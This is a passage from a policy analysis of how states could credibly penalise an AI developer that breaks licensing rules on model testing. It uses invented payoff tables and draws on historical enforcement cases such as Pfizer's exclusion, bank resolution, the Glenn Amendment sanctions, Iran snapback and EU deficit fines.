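The states could choose a punishment that leaves them better off than forgiveness would. Suppose the agreement lets a licensee that has broken the rules return only if it obeys them and pays each enforcing state 6 points a year for as long as its breach lasted. The table gives each side's position in points per year, with the licensee's losses measured relative to an unpunished breach.

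| Situation | Each enforcing state | Licensee |
|---|---|---|
| The licensee obeys | 10 | −6 |
| It breaks the rules and nobody acts | 2 | 0 |
| All three states impose a cutoff | 5 | −20 |
| It returns to the rules and the states forgive it | 10 | −6 |
| It returns to the rules and pays each state 6 | 16 | −24 |

Each state gets 16 points a year while the payments last and would drop to 10 if it ended them early. For a year of breach, the licensee pays 18 points in total. That is less than the 20 it would lose in a year of cutoff but three times the 6 it saved by cheating, so it would cheat only if it thought the chance of having to pay was below one in three.

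The design borrows from *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000), in which two players can pay each other fines. If both are rich and patient enough, some agreements pass even the stricter test. Fines alone don't work, because an offender could cheat, refuse to pay the fine and lose nothing. Baliga and Evans therefore combine the fine with a period of harsh treatment. In licensing, the cutoff has to stay in place until the licensee starts paying and resume if the payments stop.

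The licensee must also want to accept, and the gap between 18 and 20 overstates its incentive to do so. A licensee that returns has to run its tests again and loses another 6, so it loses 24 in total over the year of payments. Because the payments end after a year and the cutoff might not, it should accept only if it expects the cutoff to last more than about 15 months otherwise. A state that holds out instead of forgiving for free loses 5 points a year and eventually collects 6, which is worthwhile if it expects the licensee to give in within about 14 months.

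The two limits are so close that the result would depend on which side thought the other more stubborn. By year three the licensee has a clear advantage. A state then loses 12 points a year from a cutoff, so it would wait at most six months for its 6 points, while the licensee's limit is still about 15 months. Many states sharing the money would also be unable to wait long. If thirty of them divided the 18 points, each would receive 0.6 and would wait only about six weeks, even if it lost only 5 points a year. So something like Barrett's limit does return here, because a payment that one company can make is too small when divided among thirty governments.

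The states should fix the amount and timetable of payments before any breach. Otherwise a licensee could offer 2 points instead of 6, and a state facing a cutoff would be tempted to accept. The theory doesn't determine the amount, since Baliga and Evans show that almost any efficient division can survive renegotiation, but a sensible upper limit is 8 points a year. With payments of 6 points, a state that suffers a year of breach and then receives a year of payments gets 2 + 16 = 18 points over the two years, compared with 20 if the licensee had obeyed. With payments above 8 points, the state would gain more from a breach than from obedience, and other governments would have good reason to doubt its accusations.

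Collecting the money may be harder than setting the amount. The licensee's assets are mostly in the host state, whose courts may refuse to enforce a foreign claim. But the enforcing states are also customers and could deduct the payments from their bills. They could also require the licensee to pay each month in advance, so that it gains nothing by missing a payment, or draw on money deposited beforehand.

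Above all, the harm must have stopped before the payments begin. If the untested model stayed on sale, a state that received 6 points and suffered 8 would have 8 left. That is less than the 10 it would get from an obedient licensee but more than the 5 from a cutoff, so the states might be tempted to sell the licensee permission to go on breaking the rule. A licensee that could run its tests for 6 points would rather do that than pay 18. But if a rival was about to overtake it and a delay for testing would lose it 25 points, it would pay. The three states would then be earning money from a risk to people everywhere.

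### When a settlement is an amnesty

Governments will describe almost any deal with a licensee as a victory, but outsiders can judge it by whether the licensee ended up worse off than if it had obeyed. A settlement that leaves the licensee no worse off is an amnesty, while one that leaves it worse off is sound enforcement as long as the harm has also ended.

If a licensee cheats for a year, is cut off for two months and then returns on a promise to obey, it ends up about 3.7 points ahead, having saved 6 by cheating and lost about 2.3 in the cutoff. That is an amnesty, even if the company's chief executive apologised in public. If the licensee also pays the 18 points, it is more than 14 behind, and other licensees have no reason to copy it. A fine like the billion dollars ZTE paid reduces the gain from cheating, unlike a promise to obey a rule that already applied.

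The settlement should allow for breaches that nobody discovers. If the states catch only half of all violators, a settlement has to take at least 12 points from a licensee that saved 6. Other licensees also have to know the terms, because a confidential deal might look like an amnesty to them even if it takes a lot from the violator.

Payments are particularly useful against a licensee that releases its model early and tests it late, because a state owed 6 points would have a reason to hold out even after the danger had passed.

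An amnesty can still be the right choice, for example when a licensee breaks a rule by accident, reports it and corrects it within days. Charging that licensee 18 points would mostly discourage others from reporting their own breaches. The states could reduce the payment for breaches that licensees report themselves, as long as they decided this before anyone asked.

### Whether governments really bargain so smoothly

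All of this assumes that governments will notice and make a deal that benefits everyone. Farrell and Maskin assume "competent negotiators" who know all the payoffs. Real governments are slower. A minister who has called a company reckless on television can't easily welcome it back the following week, and three governments may want different terms. An angry public may also prefer punishment even when it is expensive. If so, a cutoff might last long enough to deter a licensee without any special design.

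Laboratory experiments give the objection some support. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Helland and Hovi 2004) tested Barrett's model on 40 students in Oslo, who played for money in groups of five or ten. After each round, there was a 90% chance that the game would continue. According to the model, doubling the cost of contributing from 6 to 12 should have raised the share of contributors in groups of five from 60% to 100%. Instead, it fell from 42.7% to 17.1%. Helland and Hovi then explained the renegotiation-proof solution and drew lots to decide who should contribute, but the share still fell when the cost doubled, from 54.1% to 16.4%. The number of contributors also rose with the size of the group, although the model implies that it should stay the same.

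These results count against Barrett's predictions about numbers. They are much weaker evidence about whether punishers accept an offer that suits everyone, because Helland and Hovi's players could not talk or make offers. Helland and Hovi report that theorists disagree about how much this matters. Barrett has suggested that talk between rounds might help, while Eric van Damme thought the logic of forgiving should convince players without any talk.

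Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, did study communication, in a game where players could cooperate only if they understood that cheating would be punished. The chance to renegotiate made collusion easier, contrary to some theoretical predictions. So people who can talk after a breach don't always let the offender off so lightly that cooperation collapses. But laboratory players bargain over small sums for an hour or two, and neither experiment included a company whose product a hospital urgently needed.

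However, slow bargaining protects the threat only if it is slow enough. In the example, after a year of breach, the states have to hold out for more than five months while each loses 5 points a year and has a reasonable offer to settle. The licensee can also hire people who know the ministers and what they want. The American ban on ZTE lasted under three months. Pride and anger may well prolong some cutoffs, but a licensee deciding whether to cheat will consider how long cutoffs usually last.

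A coalition's slowness may not protect it either, because the licensee can approach one member separately. Farrell and Maskin doubted whether their own concept suited games with more than two players, since a smaller group could make its own deal. In the example, if the licensee paid one state 7 points to return while the other two kept their markets closed, it would lose about 13.3 points in those markets. Its total loss would be about 20.3 points, more than the 18 it would pay to settle with all three. But if the other two then forgave it for nothing, it would have returned to all three markets for 7 points.

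## Choosing a penalty that enforcing states can bear

By year three of the example, each state would lose 12 points by imposing a full cutoff and only 8 by ignoring the breach. Making the licensee pay for its return doesn't help, because no state would impose the cutoff meant to force the payments. The states need a different penalty that harms the violator a lot and the enforcing state little.

Suppose the enforcing states ban only the licensee's new models, including the untested one. Hospitals and tax offices can keep using the older models, so nobody has to switch. Each state loses 1 point by doing without the newest model, 1 in lost trade and 2 through retaliation, for a total of 4. The licensee loses 9, because customers who want the latest models go to its rivals. If the ban ends the harm, each state gives up 4 points to save 8, and would still come out ahead if it lost another 2 points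 to opposition from other governments. The licensee would lose 9 points by breaking the rules and 6 by obeying them, so it obeys.

The smaller penalty can deter more because a licensee weighs a loss by its likelihood. If the licensee knows how much a cutoff would hurt the states in year three, it ignores the threat of losing 20 points but takes a nearly certain loss of 9 from a ban seriously. The advantage shrinks if the licensee can only guess at that harm. The licensee that put the chance of a cutoff at 43% faced an average loss of 8.6 points, almost as much as from the ban. The ban also deters only if the licensee thinks it is at least 67% likely (6/9), compared with 30% for a full cutoff.

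The licensee has to lose more than 6 points from the penalty, and the state has to lose less than the harm the penalty stops. The ban on new models therefore has to remove more than half of the 8 points. Choosing the penalty with the highest ratio of the licensee's loss to the state's would be a mistake, because that penalty may be too small to deter a violation. The licensee might lose 1 point from a public reprimand and the state only 0.1, but nobody would run tests to avoid a reprimand.

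The table compares the main options in year three, in points per year. All the figures are invented.

| Penalty | Loss to each state | Loss to the licensee | Does the breach end? | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cutoff | 12 | 20 | Yes | The states don't impose it |
| Ban on new models | 4 | 9 | Yes, if it covers the untested model | The licensee passes off new models as updates |
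| Withdrawal over two years | 7 | 10 | Only once the untested model goes | The states stop halfway |
| Fine | 2, minus a share of the money | 9 | No | The licensee pays and carries on |
| New contracts only for obedient licensees | 3 | 7 | No | No good rival exists |
| New management | 5 | 20 | Yes | The states control too little of the service |

### Banning new models

The American freeze on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 resembled a ban of this kind. The training limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would apply the same idea to the whole industry.

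The easiest way around the ban is to call a new model an update. Developers revise their services constantly, and a state can't refuse every revision, because some fix security holes in software that hospitals still use. The licence could define a new model by what it can do, and require approval for any change that raises an existing model's scores on agreed tests by more than a set amount.

Speed matters more for this ban than for a full cutoff. The licensee gains half a point for each month it cheats before the ban, and each month of the ban leaves it only a quarter of a point worse off than obeying would. The ban would therefore have to last twice as long as the cheating to cancel the gain. A state would find it hard to keep the ban in place that long once the model had passed its tests, so it should impose the ban within days of the release. Few customers will depend on the new model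 that early, which also keeps the state's loss near 4.

For the same reason, the ban is a poor way to collect money. A licensee under the ban would gain only 3 points a year by returning to the rules, so it wouldn't pay the 18 points that a full cutoff might extract from it at signing. States that also want a payment would need to hold the money beforehand, for example as a deposit.

The licensee could also retaliate by switching off its older models, which would raise each state's loss from 4 to 12. But it would lose 20 points a year itself, so it would gain from this only if the states gave way within about three and a half months. The threat has the same weakness as the states' own threat of a full cutoff. It would be more dangerous if the host state gave the order, since the company would bear most of the loss.

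### Slower withdrawal, fines and rival suppliers

A state can stop using the licensee entirely by withdrawing gradually. If offices left at an even pace over two years, the licensee would lose about half its business on average, or 10 points a year. The state would lose half of the 10 points that come from the weaker product, switching and lost trade, plus 2 for retaliation, for a total of 7, just under the harm of 8. The untested model has to go first, because if it went last, the withdrawal would remove only about half the harm on average, and the state would give up 7 points to avoid 4 points of harm. A long timetable also gives the licensee two years to offer discounts, and each office due to leave can ask for an extension.

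Fines have the opposite problem, because states may like them too much. If three states shared a fine of 9 points, each would receive 3, which more than covers a loss of 2 from retaliation. But the harm continues unless the fine leads the licensee to stop. A licensee that would lose 25 points by delaying in a close race would readily pay 9. *Big Penalties for Big Pharma*, by the American watchdog group POGO, argues that record fines have become just another cost of doing business for drug companies. A fine that rises every day until the breach ends is harder to treat as a routine expense.

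A tariff on the licensee's services is also a weaker penalty where customers depend heavily on them. The licensee can pass most of the tariff on to a hospital that can't switch providers.

States could also leave existing users alone and give new contracts only to licensees that have run their tests. This rewards developers for complying and gives them a reason to press for enforcement. If the contracts go to the offender's rivals in the same host state, that state's industry loses little overall and its government has less reason to retaliate. The policy fails if only one developer makes a good enough product, or if all of them have skipped the same test. It will also look like protectionism if enforcing states give the contracts to their own companies, so an open competition among compliant licensees would be safer. The policy doesn't remove the untested model, so it works best alongside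 a ban on new models.

### Keeping the service and removing the owners

Governments have faced much the same dilemma with large banks. A government may announce that it won't rescue a bank that takes foolish risks. But when the bank is about to fail, a rescue looks better than a collapse that would interrupt payments and endanger savings. Bankers and their lenders foresee this and take more risk, just as people build on the flood plain.

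After the bailouts of 2008, regulators developed a third choice called *resolution*. A public authority takes over a failing bank and keeps its essential services running, while the owners and some of the lenders bear the losses. Regulators also told the world's biggest banks to prepare "living wills", which are plans for breaking up the bank or winding it down.

In *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, calls the failures of early 2023 the first real larger-scale test of this framework. The American authorities followed it in part. According to Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took over Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank within a couple of days, set up temporary bridge banks and eventually sold them. Shareholders and certain unsecured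 lenders received no protection.

But large depositors were also supposed to be at risk, because the insurance normally covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The authorities invoked an exception and protected every deposit. They felt financial stability justified it, according to *Post-turmoil bank failure management*, a speech from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

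A week later, the Swiss authorities set the framework aside. UBS took over its rival Credit Suisse, a bank that regulators considered important to the global financial system, with the help of emergency decrees that let the central bank lend to both. The deal wiped out the holders of Credit Suisse's Additional Tier 1 bonds, which exist to absorb losses, yet shareholders kept some of their equity, as The Asian Banker's *Some lessons for crisis management from recent bank failures* describes.

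According to Investment Executive, the Financial Stability Board's review concluded that resolution had given the Swiss an "executable alternative" to the solution they preferred. Nobody can check this, because the Swiss didn't try it, and the Board was judging a framework it had helped to create. The American record fits the design rule better, because officials carried out the part of the plan that fell on owners and dropped the part that would have fallen on thousands of customers.

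In AI licensing, a similar procedure would let an administrator run the licensee's service in the enforcing states. The administrator would withdraw the untested model, keep the older ones running, and withhold the income from the owners. The owners would lose about as much as in a full cutoff, but hospitals would face little disruption.

A bank's regulator can seize its branches, accounts and staff, but an AI developer's engineers and computers may all be in the host state. The enforcing states could take over only what they already held, so they would need a licence condition requiring the developer to keep a working copy of each approved model in a data centre on their territory and giving them the right to run it after a breach. Developers would resist this for fear of theft. The copy would also become outdated, because the administrator couldn't improve it without the licensee's engineers.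 And the host state might treat the takeover as confiscation and retaliate more severely than it would against a fine, which is why the loss is 5 in the table. A compliant developer from the same host state might be the least provocative choice of administrator.

### How Pfizer avoided exclusion

Officials sometimes impose a penalty formally but remove everything that would hurt the offender. Under American law, a company convicted of certain health care crimes must be excluded from federal health programmes, including Medicare and Medicaid, for at least five years. The exclusion covers the whole company, even if patients depend on its medicines.

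The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History* describes a 2009 settlement in which Pfizer and a subsidiary agreed to pay $2.3 billion, including a $1.195 billion criminal fine, then the largest in American history. Pfizer had promoted Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug, for uses and doses that regulators had refused to approve because of safety concerns.

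Only the subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty. Slashdot's *The Short Arm of the Law* quotes a CNN investigation in which prosecutors said that excluding Pfizer would probably have led to its collapse, interrupted supplies to patients and put employees who had no part in the fraud out of work. So the government excluded the subsidiary, which had never sold a pill, and Pfizer kept selling to the programmes.

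The subsidiary in this case had already pleaded guilty in an earlier one, according to a column in Business Standard, so Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary* seems to be wrong that it existed only to take the blame in this case. The earlier case concerned a growth hormone, and Pfizer's *Pharmacia Subsidiaries Reach $34.7 Million Settlement with DOJ* announced its settlement in 2007. The earlier conviction makes the exclusion look like an even weaker penalty, since a company that already had a conviction had little left to lose.

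The penalty was substantial, but there is some evidence that earlier penalties had not deterred Pfizer. Mike Loucks, the acting US attorney in Massachusetts, said that while Pfizer was negotiating over crimes at its newly acquired subsidiary Warner-Lambert, the company was breaking the same laws elsewhere in its business.

Others think the threat of exclusion is too strong. In a paper on Mondaq, the lawyer David Ogden, who was US deputy attorney general in 2009 and 2010, concedes that the exclusion of drug companies "virtually never happens", but argues that companies still take the threat seriously. A conviction would make exclusion automatic, which would destroy the company but do the government less harm, so companies settle largely on the government's terms. Ogden wanted to limit exclusion, so he had a reason to stress its power. Still, he and Loucks could both be right. A small chance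 of ruin may persuade a company to pay billions once prosecutors have a case, yet do little to restrain sales managers who don't expect to be caught.

A licensee could copy Pfizer's arrangement by releasing its untested model through a subsidiary and having only that subsidiary cut off. The licence should therefore cover the parent and every company it controls. Making a penalty automatic may also just move the enforcer's decision to an earlier stage. In Pfizer's case, exclusion followed automatically from a conviction, but prosecutors could still choose whom to charge.

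American officials have also tried to punish executives, which leaves the medicines on sale. In 2008 they barred three Purdue Frederick executives from federal health programmes. The three had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as the officers responsible for failing to prevent misleading marketing of OxyContin, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2011). In 2011 the health department's inspector general considered excluding Howard Solomon, the head of Forest Laboratories. Contract Pharma attributes the new approach to a belief that big fines had changed nothing. The inspector general dropped the case after four months. The government had never suggested that Solomon knew of his company's crimes, so the weakness of the case may explain the decision better than a lack of resolve does.

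States in a licensing regime could bar the executives who approved an untested release from working for any licensee, with almost no harm to themselves. But most of the executives would live in the host state, which wouldn't enforce the order. The enforcing states would have to make the executives' departure a condition of the company keeping its licence, and would again have to decide what to do if the company refused.

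### Penalties that keep developers from joining

A developer can also decline to apply for a licence, so a penalty can be too heavy even when the states are willing to impose it. Let *V* be what the licence is worth to the developer each year compared with staying outside, and *F* its loss from the penalty. Let *p* be the chance that a cheater suffers the penalty, and *e* the chance that an obedient developer suffers it by mistake. The developer's yearly payoff is *V* − 6 − *eF* if it joins and obeys, *V* − *pF* if it joins and cheats, and 0 if it stays out. It joins and obeys only if

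6/(*p* − *e*) < *F* < (*V* − 6)/*e*.

The lower limit on the penalty stops cheating, and the upper limit keeps the risk of wrongful punishment from scaring off an honest developer. Suppose *V* is 8 and the states catch half of all cheaters but wrongly punish one in ten obedient developers. The penalty must then lie between 15 and 20 points. The ban on new models, at 9 points, is too light, and a full cutoff, at 20, leaves an honest developer with nothing to gain from a licence.

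Better testing would lower the smallest penalty that works and raise the largest. If the states caught 80% of cheaters and wrongly punished only 5% of obedient developers, any penalty between 8 and 40 points would work, and the ban on new models would be enough. States should make few errors in enforcing a rule against refusing testers, because violations are easy to judge.

The upper limit matters in this example because the regime treats former licensees worse than developers that never joined. If an unlicensed company can still sell to private firms, a licence may be worth only 8 points, while a cutoff that forbids all dealings would take away 20. If the states shut out unlicensed developers too, the licence would be worth 20, and with the poorer testing the upper limit would rise from 20 to 140. A licence may also be worth less when fewer states take part. If three states make it worth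 8 points, two might make it worth only 5.3, which is less than the 6-point burden of obeying, and nobody would apply.

The calculation covers one decision by one developer and assumes that the developer cares only about average outcomes. A small company that a wrongful penalty would bankrupt might stay away even if the penalty were well below the upper limit.

### Enforcement steps in a draft treaty

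The draft treaty on superintelligence sets out fairly detailed enforcement steps. Any member can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modelled, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can help to judge it.

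If the council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. They are a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that takes Protective Actions must publish its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the coalition confirms that the dangerous activity has ended.

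Taking away hardware fits the design rule well because the offender loses its ability to train new models while other countries keep the AI services they already use. This penalty would be riskier against a licensee that trained models and served customers on the same chips, because the company could choose which customers to drop and might start with those in the enforcing states.

The draft lists measures that the council may take but doesn't require it to take any. The council needs consensus to order an inspection of a suspected site, so the United States could block an inspection of an American company. A closely related text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a 15-member council that would decide by majority, with no veto. That council would be better at judging a licensee from a powerful host state, but the state would be less likely to sign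 the treaty.

### Making a cutoff cheaper in advance

States can also prepare so that they lose less from a full cutoff. The simplest way is to give part of every important job to a second supplier. Suppose this reduces the work of switching from 5 points to 1 in year three, and the loss from using a weaker product from 3 to 2. States would then lose 7 points from a full cutoff instead of 12, so the threat would be credible again as long as other governments didn't object. The licensee would also have less business to lose. If the second supplier had 30% of the work, the licensee would lose about 14 points in a cutoff instead of 20, which is still far more than the 6 it would save by cheating.

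A second supplier costs money every year, even if nobody breaks the rules. If the extra contracts and training cost 1 point a year, they would be worth buying if they lowered the yearly chance of an unpunished breach by at least one in eight. That condition is easy to meet in year three, when the licensee would otherwise be sure to cheat.

States should practise switching suppliers as well as plan for it. Each hospital or tax office could run on its second supplier for a week every year and record what stopped working, how long the repairs took and what they cost. Publishing the overall results, without the details that would help an attacker, would show the licensee that the state could manage without it. A secret plan would still reduce the disruption from a cutoff but would do much less to prevent a breach.

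States could make the licensee help, just as regulators make banks write living wills. Its licence could require it to let customers export their data and settings in a standard form, and to keep up-to-date instructions for moving to another supplier. The licensee would have little reason to write good instructions, so the states would need to test them during the yearly exercise.

The bank failures also suggest preparing for the first few weeks of a cutoff. Investment Executive reports that the Financial Stability Board's lessons included the need for a temporary public source of cash and for banks to be ready to use it. In a cutoff, computing power would run short because every customer would turn to the second supplier at once. The states could pay that supplier to keep capacity in reserve, or hold some themselves. At least part of the reserve should run open-weight models, in case one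 host state withdrew both suppliers.

Individual offices are unlikely to do any of this unless they are required to. A hospital that keeps two suppliers pays the extra cost itself, while the whole country benefits from the more credible threat. This is free-riding again, this time within one government. A finance ministry could deal with it by paying for the second contract.

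## Making a penalty hard to abandon

A state that has prepared a second AI supplier may need nothing more to carry out its threat in year three. A state without one can still make its threat credible with a *commitment device*, an arrangement made in advance that causes it to lose more if it backs down.

To work, a device must make a state that backs down in year three lose at least 4 extra points a year, because a cutoff loses it 12 points and ignoring the breach loses it 8. If other governments oppose the cutoff, the minimum rises to 6. If the state is one of three and its own cutoff ends only a third of the harm, the cutoff spares it about 2.7 points, and the minimum is about 9.3. A one-time forfeit may also be too small. A forfeit of 5 points is more than one year's gap of 4 but less than two years' gap of 8, so a state that expected a two-year dispute would accept the forfeit and go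 on buying.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by making some of his own options worse. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to persuade the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because any buyer would say it. Schelling's advice is to "make it true" by betting a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, in a form that he can't revoke and the seller can check. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

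Schelling also saw a weakness in the bet. The $5,000 would only change hands, so if the seller could bring the third party into the negotiation, the three of them could cancel the bet and share the gain. A commitment device therefore needs a third party who is hard to reach or can't be persuaded to release the state.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two ways a commitment can weaken over time. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has changed what is at stake, and the officials who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Both problems also occur in licensing. If dependence kept growing at the same rate, the loss from a cutoff would reach nearly 17 points by the end of year five, and a device that added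 4 points would no longer be enough. The consequences of backing down also have to fall on whichever government is in office when the breach happens, which may have opposed the agreement from the start.

### Laws that require a penalty

A legislature can order the government to punish and give it no discretion. The United States had such a law for nuclear tests. Section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act, known as the Glenn Amendment, requires economic and military sanctions for certain kinds of nuclear proliferation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed at the end of the month. President Clinton imposed the sanctions on both countries almost at once because the law gave him no power to waive them.

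Congress began to undo the sanctions within weeks. The sanctions had stopped the government-backed finance that American wheat growers relied on, and Pakistan was a big buyer at wheat auctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*, the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm exports before the auctions took place. Clinton signed the exemption on 14 July, nine weeks after India's first test. The Congressional Research Service adds that the same act freed government finance for medicine and private loans for fertiliser exports. In October Congress allowed the president to waive other sanctions for a year, which he did on 1 December. It later allowed him to waive all of them indefinitely. Glenn resisted by threatening to filibuster a wider waiver.

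The law made the government act, but it didn't prevent the tests, although India and Pakistan could both read it. Perhaps they expected Congress to relent, or perhaps they wanted the tests so much that even lasting sanctions wouldn't have stopped them. We can't tell which from how quickly Congress retreated, but we can see how easy it was for Congress to change its mind. The unanimous vote suggests that no senator expected to suffer for helping farmers. In AI licensing, hospitals would be in the farmers' position, and a vote to let them keep their scheduling software would probably be just as easy.

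Still, the penalty stayed in force while Congress debated, and a delay like this can deter cheating. A full cutoff has to last a little over five months to cancel the 6 points that a licensee saves by cheating for a year. Suppose the legislature exempted hospitals and tax offices after two months, halving the licensee's loss, and lifted the rest after six and a half months. This is roughly the timetable of 1998. The licensee would end up only 3.8 points worse off than if it had obeyed during those months, which is less than the 6 it had saved. Without the early exemptions, the same six and a half months would have left it about 7.6 points worse off, more than it had saved.

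Legislators could make the penalty harder to abandon by writing the exemptions into the original law, so that the most sympathetic customers would have no reason to ask for more. They could also let other licensees sue a government that failed to impose the penalty, since developers that paid for their own tests would be keen to sue. A determined majority could still repeal the law.

### Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

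The 2015 nuclear deal lifted United Nations sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The negotiators worried that if Iran broke the limits, one of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto new sanctions, as Just Security explains. They therefore had the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on reimposing them. Under the resolution, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to vote. If the motion failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the motion, and no other member could veto their return. This became known as *snapback*.

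The resolution left some room for leniency. The state that gave notice could stop the process within the 30 days by reporting that the problem was solved. The returning sanctions did not apply retroactively to earlier contracts, so companies could deal with Iran without fearing that a later snapback would make their past business illegal. The arrangement was due to expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

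Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the expiry date. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* reports that the Council failed to extend the relief and that the sanctions returned on 27 September. Their return legally required every member state to observe an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on certain assets again.

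Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out their argument. The nuclear deal, annexed to the resolution, provides steps for settling disputes, including a joint commission, a meeting of ministers and an advisory board. Russia and China say that the Europeans had to complete these steps before giving notice, so the notice was void and the sanctions expired in October 2025. The Europeans had used much the same argument against Iran when it cut back its commitments after the United States left the deal. The Europeans now point to the paragraph on snapback, which mentions only the notice and the 30 days.

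The two countries could make enforcement harder without winning this argument. The committee that oversees the sanctions needs consensus for every decision, even to adopt an agenda. By September 2026 it still had no chair and could do no work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the panel of experts that would have investigated violations, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, but the panel needed a fresh majority and could be vetoed. A licensing agreement that copied snapback should also apply it to its inspectors and budget.

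Snapback was designed to overcome a veto, and it did. It had little effect on states that didn't want to enforce the sanctions, because ignoring them carries no penalty beyond other governments' disapproval. *Snapback*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicted that Russia's and China's refusal to enforce the sanctions would make other states feel free to ignore them too. It also predicted that the practical impact would be limited in any case, because many companies had avoided Iran for years. The refusal may therefore have affected trade less than the diplomatic quarrel suggests.

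In licensing, a similar clause would stop one reluctant member from blocking a joint cutoff. Each state would still have to take the product away from its own hospitals, at a loss of 12 points. The clause might remove the 2 points of foreign opposition, because a state could say it was only carrying out a binding decision, but it would add almost nothing to what a state loses by backing down.

The states that could trigger snapback also chose when to do so. The Europeans began the dispute procedure against Iran in 2020, then waited more than five years. They acted when the power was about to expire, which suggests that an expiry date can force a decision that an open-ended power doesn't. The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but the attempt failed because most of the Council, including Britain and France, held that it was no longer entitled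 to. To avoid both the delay and the dispute over who may act, a licensing agreement could have the process start automatically when a panel of testers finds a breach.

### Fines that pass unless a majority objects

The European Union's budget rules show what can happen when a single institution decides whether a penalty goes ahead. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3% of national income, and the EU can eventually fine a country that persistently exceeds the limit. In 2003, France and Germany both exceeded it. The European Commission recommended moving each of them a step closer to a fine, but this required the approval of a large majority of the finance ministers. On 25 November the ministers refused and put both procedures on hold. The following July, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension, but it held that the ministers' failure to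 adopt the Commission's recommendations was not a decision it could overturn. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU adopted a reform in 2011 to try to prevent a repeat. A fine that the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a large majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. A minority of ministers, which in 2003 was enough to block a penalty, can now be enough to keep one in place.

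The reform had its first serious test in July 2016, when the ministers confirmed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. This obliged the Commission to recommend fines of up to 0.2% of national income, or about 2 billion euros for Spain. But the rules also allowed the Commission to reduce or cancel a fine if the country gave good reasons. On 27 July it recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed in August.

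There were good reasons for leniency. Spain had very high unemployment and only a caretaker government, both countries had made painful reforms, and Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier. But the Commission had also shown that it would treat countries differently for political reasons. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said in May that France received leeway on its deficit "because it is France". The reversed vote made it very hard for ministers to block a fine that the Commission wanted, but it gave the Commission no new reason to want one. Governments that used to put pressure on each other now put it on the Commission.

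A licensing regime with the same rule would face the same difficulty if a secretariat had to recommend the cutoff, because the host state and the dependent members would all press the secretariat. The regime could require the secretariat to recommend a cutoff whenever a licensee refuses a test, with no power to reduce the penalty, but then the members would lobby over whether a refusal had occurred.

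### Giving the decision to somebody else

Governments face a similar temptation over inflation. They promise stable prices and later want to let prices rise a little faster to reduce unemployment. Workers and firms foresee this and build it into wages, so inflation rises and unemployment stays where it was. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that a society can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

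In the same way, a state could leave the cutoff decision to an agency that counts the harm from a breach at 1.6 times the state's own figure. In year three the agency would compare 12.8 points of harm with a loss of 12 and impose the cutoff.

Rogoff also found that the central banker shouldn't care about inflation alone, because a banker who did would respond badly to an economic shock. If a war raised the cost of a cutoff to 30 points, an agency with a weight of 1.6 would hold back, while an agency that ignored costs would go ahead. Even this moderate weight has drawbacks in ordinary times. When a cutoff costs 5 points, as it does at signing, the agency would punish any breach that did more than 3.1 points of harm, although the state loses by punishing a breach that did less than 5.

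The main objection to delegating penalties to an agency is that the government can dismiss the agency's head or change its powers, and it would do so for the same reasons that made it want to back down. The economist Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegating to a central bank moves the problem without solving it. But when a government interferes with its central bank, investors may demand higher interest rates within days, which discourages interference. Investors would not do this if a government overruled an AI licensing agency, so the law would have to discourage it in another way, for example by requiring a vote in parliament and a published explanation.

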